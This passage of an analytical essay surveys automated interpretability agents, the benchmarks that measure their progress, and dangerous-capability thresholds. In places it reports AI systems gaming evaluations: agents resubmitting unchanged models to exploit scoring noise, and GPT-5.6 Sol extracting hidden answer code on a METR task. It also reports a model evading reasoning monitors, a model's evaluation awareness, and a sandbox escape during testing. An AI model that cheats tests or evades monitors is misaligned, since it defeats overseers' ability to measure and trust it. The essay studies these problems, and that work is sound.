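Both agents abandoned their best ideas too quickly. The detector agent tried six approaches, mostly on small or artificial tests, and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that the model's internals offered no advantage. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since six failures can't show that every approach would fail. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five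 hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never restarted with a different approach. An agent that gets a low score on the autoencoder benchmark can drop its latest change and try another, but fixing a rejected paper may require undoing a decision made several days earlier, and the review doesn't necessarily identify which one.

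Unlike Goodfire's agents, these did not exaggerate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and their final papers were, if anything, too heavily hedged. The studies were still weak because their experiments were poorly chosen.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the first scaffold had caused the problems. This agent found a dataset with real changes for testing its detector, but its experiments were too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

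### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

The same model did much better when it could score its own attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten undesired behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. This is not interpretability research, but some of the agents' methods borrowed from it. For example, several edited the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests.

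Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, a measure that makes it hard to score well while neglecting one benchmark. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4.

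Anthropic reports that the agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one. Much of the agents' advantage probably came from repeated testing, since starting them from a researcher's idea made no clear difference.

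Choosing the method with the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which involved this kind of resubmission.

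Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method for each behaviour beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The chosen methods also worked on larger models and in nearly all Petri audits. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

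### When somebody has to judge the finding

Kirgis's and Chen's agents used the same underlying model, and the agents whose papers were rejected had more time, so model ability and time can't explain the difference in results. The successful agents could try an idea, get a score soon afterwards and try another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem with a measurable outcome.

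An interpretability study usually produces an explanation, so someone has to judge whether it is true. By contrast, a training method that makes a model less deceptive on new tests has succeeded even if nobody understands why it works. Some interpretability tasks, such as recovering known features or finding planted behaviours, can be scored automatically, and agents should improve fastest on these, at least when the targets are artificial.

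*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people cannot judge research reliably, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may not extend to research that people cannot judge reliably.

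Automated reviewers could help if they can tell good studies from bad ones. In Kirgis's experiments, the agents' own reviewer never accepted their drafts, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. Testing these reviewers on a mix of studies already known to be sound or flawed would show whether they can tell the difference.

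## How much performance has improved since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers went from having GPT-4 label single neurons to having agents search models for hidden objectives and write whole papers. Agents now attempt much more, but it is unclear how much better they have become at any one task, because almost every study used its own task, target model and scoring rule. The table gives the main results. Scores are comparable only within a row, where they come from the same test.

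| Study | Date | Task | Systems and scores | Human or expert reference | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Explain neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4: 0.151 | Contractors did better | Simulation score, prompted GPT-4 |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 2023 | Describe a function's hidden concept | GPT-3.5: 0.39; GPT-4: 0.56 | None | Three-way choice (chance 0.33) |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | 2024 | Describe neurons in ResNet-152 | MILAN: 66.0%; MAIA: 78.5% | 85.5% | People pick the activating photographs (chance 25%) |
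| Choi and colleagues | October 2024 | Explain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini: 0.38 | 0.34 | Simulation score, prompted Llama 3.1 70B |
| Choi and colleagues | October 2024 | The same explanations | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini: 0.61 | 0.55 | Simulation score, fine-tuned simulator |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Find a hidden objective | One investigator: 13%; pooled investigators: 42% | Three of four teams won | Known answer |
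| Han and colleagues | 2025 | Explain autoencoder features | GPT-5, one attempt: 0.64; SAGE: 0.71 | None | Simulation score |
| Treutlein and colleagues | January 2026 | Identify three saboteurs | Agent's own summary: 1 of 3 | Person reading the agent's transcripts: 3 of 3 | Known answer |
| Haklay and colleagues | March 2026 | Group the heads of the indirect-object circuit | One-shot prompt: −0.08; agent: 0.03 | 0.21 | Silhouette score |
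| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2026 | Find planted behaviours | Chat alone: 35.5%; scaffolded text completion: 58.0% | None | Any of ten guesses is right |
| He and colleagues | 2026 | Explain features in Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini: 21%; GPT-5: 39%; SAEExplainer: 46% | None | Share of new texts that activate the feature |
| Khan and colleagues | June 2026 | Work out a small model's task from its circuit | HyVE with Qwen3 Coder: 25%; with Gemini 3.1 Pro: 83% | None | Language-model judges, known answer |
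| Kirgis and colleagues | July 2026 | Write a research paper | Claude Opus 4.8: 1 and 2 out of 6 | None | Reviews by the original authors |
| Tan and colleagues | September 2026 | Find the feature for a concept | GPT-5.5: 54.3; GPT-5.6 Sol: 57.3; Claude Opus 4.8: 62.6; Claude Opus 5: 65.4; Kimi K3: 65.8 | 85.6 | Average of rank, activation and steering |

Scores expressed as a percentage of the human or expert score on the same task are probably not comparable across studies, because the later tasks are likely harder and each reference measures something different. One reference is a person with about three attempts per neuron, and another is a feature that experts had checked on the scoring texts. On Llama neurons in 2024, the machine's explanations scored 111% of the human average. MAIA's descriptions reached 92% of the human score in the same year, and the best agent in SAEScientist-Bench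 reached 77% of the expert's in 2026. The lower percentage in 2026 therefore probably doesn't mean that machines are falling behind people.

### How much of the neuron-score gain comes from the measure

The largest apparent improvement on one kind of task is the rise in neuron scores from 0.151 to 0.61 in 17 months. The score of 0.38 for the same explanations under a prompted simulator splits this rise into two almost equal parts:

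0.61 − 0.151 = (0.61 − 0.38) + (0.38 − 0.151) = 0.230 + 0.229

The 0.230 gain comes entirely from switching to a fine-tuned simulator. The new simulator raised the score of the human expert's explanations by nearly as much, from 0.34 to 0.55, so it raises scores regardless of who writes the explanations.

The 0.229 figure is harder to interpret because almost everything else changed too. The target was Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-2 XL, and the texts were different. The explainer was a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with 25 attempts per neuron. It received highlighted words instead of a list of tokens and activations. The prompted simulator was also a different model from OpenAI's.

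One check by Choi and colleagues suggests that the new setting raised scores. When they gave an ordinary GPT-4o mini the evidence in OpenAI's original format, its explanations still scored above 0.151. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so it probably did not outperform GPT-4 through skill alone. The Llama neurons or the texts may have been easier to explain, or extra attempts may have helped. But OpenAI had found that scores fall as target models grow, and Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. If that pattern holds across model families, the explainer improved more than the scores suggest.

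The published numbers therefore do not show how much better machines have become at explaining neurons. Running the 2024 explainer on GPT-2 XL's neurons, with OpenAI's texts and simulator, would mostly answer this. GPT-4 did worse than people in 2023, while a fine-tuned explainer narrowly beat a human expert in 2024. This is some evidence of progress, although the 2024 explainer had more attempts than the expert.

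### Better backbones

To isolate the effect of the backbone, Khan and colleagues kept HyVE's scaffold and the test fixed and changed only the model. HyVE described 25% of whole tasks correctly with Qwen3 Coder 30B and 83% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the Qwen model is small and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is a leading commercial model. Much of the difference therefore reflects model size rather than release date.

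Successive models from one developer are a better guide to progress over time. In tests by Schwettmann and colleagues, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same agent raised the score by 0.17 on entity functions and by 0.41 on relation functions. These gains are large, but they cover only one model upgrade early in the period.

SAEScientist-Bench includes a much more recent step. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 both ran in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and the overall score rose from 62.57 to 65.41. This rise of 2.8 points could easily be chance. Each model attempted the full benchmark three times, with standard deviations between runs of 5.42 and 0.41, so the standard error of the difference is

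√(5.42²/3 + 0.41²/3) ≈ 3.1

which is larger than the difference itself. OpenAI's models improved by a similar amount, from 54.34 with GPT-5.5 to 57.28 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Here the scaffold changed as well, because GPT-5.5 ran in Cursor and Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

### Better scaffolds

The best-known gain from a scaffold is the rise from 13% to 42% in the hidden-objective game. Anthropic achieved this by pooling many investigators, so the gain reflects both a better scaffold and many more attempts.

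AuditBench provides a cleaner comparison because the investigator's backbone and token limit stay the same. Scaffolding the text-completion tool raised the success rate from roughly 35% to 58.0%. The difference is largest for behaviours that were learned from documents and that the scaffolded tool reliably exposes. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent with the plain tool found these in only about 15% of runs.

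Even this comparison does not keep total computation fixed, because the scaffolded tool collects far more samples per call. A stronger backbone might also benefit less from the scaffold, so one can't assume that an agent with both would improve by the sum of their separate gains.

Changing a benchmark can also raise or lower its scores. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a score of about 37% for chat alone. After they retrained some of the targets, the score was 35.5%, with Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. A reader who compared only the two scores might wrongly conclude that auditing had become slightly worse.

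*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) raises another concern, that some target models may show their planted behaviour only weakly. It screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently the versions built on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference from ordinary Qwen3 14B also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. A model that fails this strict check may still show its behaviour often enough for an agent to notice, and the success rates in the table come from the Llama versions. Still, agents may miss some behaviours because they are weak in the target, in which case the success rates would understate how much agents have improved.

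### More attempts

Extra attempts can raise a score even if the system does not improve at all. Transluce's test of this is clean, because the explainer, the simulator and the neurons stay the same while only the number of explanations changes. In the example where five explanations of one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, choosing one at random gives an expected score of 0.25. Choosing the best of several random ones gives:

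| Explanations considered | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.86 |

The average gain is smaller than this neuron's. Some of the gain might also be luck, since the explanations were chosen by their scores on a particular set of excerpts. Choi and colleagues checked this by scoring the chosen explanations of 100 neurons on new excerpts, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. Most of the gain therefore holds on other text.

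A model can seem better in a study that reports the best of several attempts than in one that reports the average. In SAEScientist-Bench, each agent made three attempts at each task. If it could keep the feature that steered best from those three, its steering score would rise by 4 to 15 points, and by 9.9 on average. That average gain is almost as large as the 10.9-point gap between the best and worst of the ten agents on their ordinary steering scores. To achieve it, however, an agent would have to know which attempt had succeeded, and the benchmark's search tool did not allow this.

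### The link with general ability

Tan and colleagues also compared their results with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models on a range of tasks. Only four of the ten agents used a model with an index score at a comparable reasoning setting.

| Model | Intelligence Index | SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 |
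| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 |

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models in the two columns. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The two orders differ only in the last two places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. With four models, 4 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random order would do as well one time in six. Sol, the model out of place, was the only one of the four that ran in Codex, so the scaffold might be responsible for the mismatch.

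The correlation also varies by skill, from 1.0 for the activation score to 0.4 for rank and steering. General ability may help more with distinguishing concepts than with finding a feature that changes the model's output. With four models, though, a change of one or two places can produce a difference this large.

The result fits the broader pattern in HyVE's scores, where the weakest backbone gave the worst explanations. More capable language models will probably make better interpretability agents in most cases. But the four models' index scores are within five points of one another, so we can infer little from them about how a model from 2023 or 2024 would perform, and we cannot tell how much performance improves per year.

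Tan and colleagues tested ten recent models, so their benchmark compares current options but does not show how quickly performance has improved. They could have estimated a trend by including leading models from each year since 2023 and plotting scores against release dates, even if they tested all the models at one time.

### Is there a yearly rate?

The results in the table are not enough to calculate a yearly rate of improvement for any interpretability task. The neuron scores are more than a year apart but were not measured on a common scale. The two results in the hidden-objective game come from the same study, AuditBench has used only one backbone model as its investigator, and HyVE's four backbone models were all in use in 2026.

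The closest available comparison over time is on explaining autoencoder features. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's explanations scored 21% and GPT-5's scored 39% on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI released these models 13 months apart, in July 2024 and August 2025, but the 18-percentage-point difference doesn't measure how fast the best available models improved. GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model, while GPT-5 was its flagship. The GPT-4o mini explanations also came from Neuronpedia's default pipeline, which may have used different prompts. A flagship model from 2024 with the same prompts might have scored much closer to 39%.

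AgenticInterpBench would be a good test for measuring a rate, because its circuits have known answers and HyVE could run the same procedure with older and newer backbones. It is large enough to detect big improvements but not small ones. For two models that each describe about 75% of the 84 tasks correctly, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 84) ≈ 0.067

so a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 75% and 83%, are closer than that. Comparing the models task by task would make the test more sensitive. Researchers would also need to add new circuits, because Khan and colleagues have published the benchmark and later models may have seen its answers in training.

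## Why the trend is hard to extrapolate

Published results don't give a yearly rate of improvement, but two scores on SAEScientist-Bench are close enough to a before-and-after measurement to try a projection. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, averaged 54.34 over three runs (standard deviation 2.80). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 57.28 (standard deviation 0.86). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, so the two models are roughly two and a half months apart.

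### A projection from two models

The gain is 2.94 points in two and a half months, and Sol is still 28.28 points below the expert reference of 85.56. At that pace, scores would reach the expert's level in about 24 months, in July 2028.

The gain itself is uncertain. Its standard error is

√(2.80²/3 + 0.86²/3) ≈ 1.69

which gives a rough 95% interval of 2.94 ± 1.96 × 1.69, or −0.4 to 6.3 points. At the top of this interval the line arrives in June 2027, and at the bottom it never arrives. Even this range is too narrow. With three runs per model, the multiplier should be nearly 4 instead of 1.96, which almost doubles the width.

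The date also depends on what is extrapolated and on the assumed shape of the curve.

| Score extrapolated | Change per step | Reaches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, best estimate | +2.94 | July 2028 |
| Overall, top of the interval | +6.3 | June 2027 |
| Overall, bottom of the interval | −0.4 | Never |
| Overall, starting from Kimi K3's 65.82 | +2.94 | December 2027 |
| Activation only | +5.84 | November 2026 |
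| Steering only | +6.97 | May 2027 |
| Rank only | −3.98 | Never |
| Overall, closing 9.4% of the remaining gap each time | Shrinking | Never, but within a point by 2033 |

Two points cannot show whether progress follows a straight line or the curve in the last row, because both pass through them exactly.

The gain also comes almost entirely from one kind of task. In Tan and colleagues' results by category, the score on the six language tasks rises from 31.1 for GPT-5.5 to 40.7 for Sol, while the average on the other 14 tasks rises by only about 0.1 points. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the share of language tasks in the benchmark. Sol also used a different scaffold, which may account for some of the gain.

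### A series with a common unit

Software tasks have a much better series. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this unit, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed human experts on each task, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

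p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the model's chance of success, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, and it puts models released years apart on one scale. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's series also has far more than two points, but its slope depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the shorter doubling time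 multiplies the horizon by about 48 instead of about 21.

The larger problem was at the top of the range, where the best models failed few tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that noise in the human times might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for it could lower them by about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

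GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is scored. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

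METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that the tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes part of the difference to automatic scoring, which favours tidy tasks. METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

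The software trend can't simply be applied to interpretability either. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Nobody has measured where interpretability falls in that range. Much interpretability work is programming, which suggests a long horizon, but agents have often misinterpreted the results of experiments they programmed correctly.

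### Biases that more data would not remove

More models and more runs would narrow the interval around the projected date of July 2028, but they would not correct errors that affect every point in the series. Most of the errors likely in interpretability would make that date too early.

A change in how progress is measured can move the projected date earlier or later. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an extreme example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. If an earlier model had been tested only with the standard scaffold and Astra only with the adapted one, 37 points of the apparent progress would have come from the change of scaffold.

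Ceilings distort trends in scores. Suppose a score follows an S-shaped curve and ability grows by the same amount at each step. The score might go from 50 to 62, 73, 82, 88 and 92. A straight line through the first two values would predict a score of 92 after about three and a half steps, but the score takes five. Someone who looked only at the last two values would wrongly conclude that ability had nearly stopped growing. Fitting an S-curve does not solve this because, as METR warns, small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. In feature explanation, the ceiling is unknown and probably below 100%, since many features have no coherent pattern to explain.

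An agent's average score can match an expert's long before the agent is reliable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon lies in that range, but running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails. An audit requires reliability as well as a high average. If an agent has a 90% chance of finding each of five independent faults, it finds all five only 59% of the time. To find all five 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result.

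Selecting good runs can hide the gap between an agent's best result and its usual one. In the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent's groupings of the acronym heads had an average silhouette score of −0.02, but its best grouping scored 0.30, nearly twice the published grouping's 0.16. Plotting best runs over time would therefore show agents overtaking the experts on this circuit, while plotting averages would show them far behind. Forecasts based on best runs will predict that agents reach a given level too early, as will forecasts based on average success when the work requires reliability.

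Testing agents on problems with published answers inflates their scores, and this bias grows with time. Claude Opus 4.1 had already memorised the indirect-object circuit, and each newer model can learn from more papers, code and discussion. A newer model may therefore remember an answer that an older one had to work out, so memorisation steepens the trend as well as raising the scores. Haklay and colleagues ran Claude without a search tool, but an agent with one could look up the answer during the test. The projected date is therefore too early for work on models that nobody has analysed.

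The choice of target models is another reason to expect an extrapolated date to be too early. Many of the tests use small or old models, such as Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 Small, but developers mainly need to understand their newest ones. If newer models are harder to explain, as OpenAI's first neuron study suggests, an agent could match the expert on Gemma while falling further behind on the newest models. Some methods may scale well, especially those that train a copy of the target to describe its own activations. But a series of tests on a fixed target cannot show whether agents are improving faster than new models become harder to explain, because only the agents change.

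The direction of the bias from planted behaviours is less certain, because they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. On balance they are probably easier, since researchers have already thought of them, and this would make the extrapolated date too early.

Auditing tests also rarely include a target that behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Success against today's targets would then overstate success against later ones. It may also become unclear whether finding fewer faults is a good sign. METR, which saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, says that far fewer visible faults in future models could make it more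 concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

### The last step may be the slowest

An explanation is of little use until somebody has checked it, and checking may improve more slowly than the rest of the work. Suppose people originally spend a share v of a study's time on validation, and agents make everything else s times faster. The whole study then becomes faster by a factor of

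1 / (v + (1 − v)/s)

If validation takes 20% of a study's time and the rest becomes ten times faster, the whole study becomes only about 3.6 times faster. It cannot become more than five times faster until validation also speeds up. A forecast based on how quickly agents produce explanations would therefore predict trustworthy explanations too early.

METR's newest tests give some evidence that this kind of judgement lags. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results from MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than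 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is similar to an interpretability agent's task of choosing a test that could prove its explanation wrong. The article suggests that the lag exists because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. These results do not show that validation will stay slow, since much of the checking in interpretability, such as rerunning code or repeating an ablation, has a clear answer.

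### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress show the risk of adding several years to any projection to account for the biases above, as a sceptic might.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long it would be at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a median of 24 because progress might have accelerated. She gave an 80% probability that the horizon would be less than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

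The working week reported in November, about 40 hours, is well above her first median and well below her second guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between and the year was not over. She knew the data well, yet she had revised her forecast by a factor of four within weeks.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research may also have been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes an investigation of Anthropic by METR. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His forecast may have been off by less than this comparison suggests, because the two figures may not measure quite the same thing and METR's interval runs from about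 1.3 to 3.

Benchmarks can also go from almost impossible to nearly solved quickly. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on that FrontierMath tier. The FrontierMath score comes from a corrected set of problems, and the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on an adapted scaffold, but even the 62.7% scored without that scaffold is a large rise in six months.

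Scores on SAEScientist-Bench could jump just as abruptly. A program and a language-model judge compute them, so developers could train agents on many similar tasks. Giving agents a tool for testing steering, which they lacked, could also raise scores quickly. If either happened, the July 2028 date from a straight line through GPT-5.5 and Sol would be too late. Such a jump would be good evidence that agents had improved at feature search, but weaker evidence that they had improved at audits, because audits of real models have no known answer to score against.

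### What a usable series would need

METR's most useful idea to copy is measuring tasks by how long they take human experts. Interpretability researchers have already recorded some of these times, from a few minutes to describe a neuron to about a day to find a few related neurons by hand. A benchmark with many tasks of each length could show whether agents were progressing from tasks that take experts minutes to tasks that take them days. Several experts would have to attempt each task, particularly the long ones, because METR's experience shows that relying on one person's time or a guess can add a lot of noise.

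Long tasks may need a different measure. Cotra notes that a month-long software project often divides into parts that several people can do at once, so the hours one person would need may exaggerate its difficulty. Similarly, labelling a million features would take one person years, but it is a short task repeated a million times. Following a single unexplained behaviour through a large model may be much harder to divide, and a benchmark should count only tasks that are hard to divide as long.

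Measuring a trend requires older models, which may not stay available. When METR changed its tasks, it could not re-measure all 33 of its earlier models, partly because some had been withdrawn. Interpretability researchers should therefore run their agents on older models while they still can, with the same tools, token limits and rules about cheating as for new ones. When they add harder tasks, they should keep some of the old ones to link the two scales.

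Three runs per model are too few to detect small gains. If the variation between runs stayed the same, measuring the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol to within 1.5 points would take about 15 runs of each model. More runs would reduce only the noise between runs. The contrast between the language tasks and the other 14 shows that a larger and more varied set of tasks matters at least as much.

The tasks should have known answers that researchers keep private and regularly replace. The target models should vary in size and include a recent large model, some models with nothing planted in them, and some that behave well when they suspect a test. Researchers should report the success rate on each task across repeated runs and record how long people need to check each answer. If agents' horizons grew while that time stayed the same, the series would show that checking answers had become the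 limit.

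## Whether automated interpretability is arriving before dangerous capability

Whether automated interpretability is arriving before dangerous capability depends on what counts as each. By October 2024, language models could label neurons about as well as an expert, nine months before OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology. But agents still can't reliably find a model's hidden objective, and OpenAI already has a model that it believes can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems.

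### Four levels of automated interpretability

The tasks that agents have attempted fall roughly into four levels:

- Labelling features: reached by October 2024, when machine-written descriptions of Llama neurons outscored an expert's. The labels summarise the text that activates a neuron and often fail to predict its effect on the output.
- Finding the feature for a concept and confirming its effect: partly reached. In September 2026, the best agents came close to the expert reference at separating a concept from similar ones, but their features had only about half its steering score.
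- Reliably exposing a planted objective: not reached. Agents often succeed, but the best tool in AuditBench averaged 58% and did far worse on behaviours learned from demonstrations.
- Producing studies that experts accept: not reached. Expert reviewers rejected both of the agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues submitted to them in July 2026, although two papers are thin evidence.

Developers most need to find the undesired behaviours that ordinary training has produced in a new model, which goes beyond all four. Nobody can score this directly, because nobody has a full list of those behaviours.

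### When models reached the danger thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level in biology could help people with little training create known biological threats. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and first treated one as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

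OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed them on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

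Anthropic defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

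Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the evidence. Teams used the model on difficult research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

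The threshold for AI research has changed most recently, and Anthropic's version concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September, the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in an amended stock-market prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As of October, OpenAI and Google had apparently not declared that they had reached their own AI-research thresholds.

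These are the dates of company decisions, and the capability may have arrived earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That would put the crossing almost four months before the declaration. Anthropic warned investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

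Definitions of dangerous capability also change over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Definitions differ between companies too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, and thezvi describes Mythos 5.2's results as essentially at the test's ceiling. OpenAI considers Astra Critical, while Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 cannot conduct cyber operations completely autonomously with novel offensive capabilities. The models may differ in ways this test cannot detect, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the companies' different thresholds.

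### Which came first

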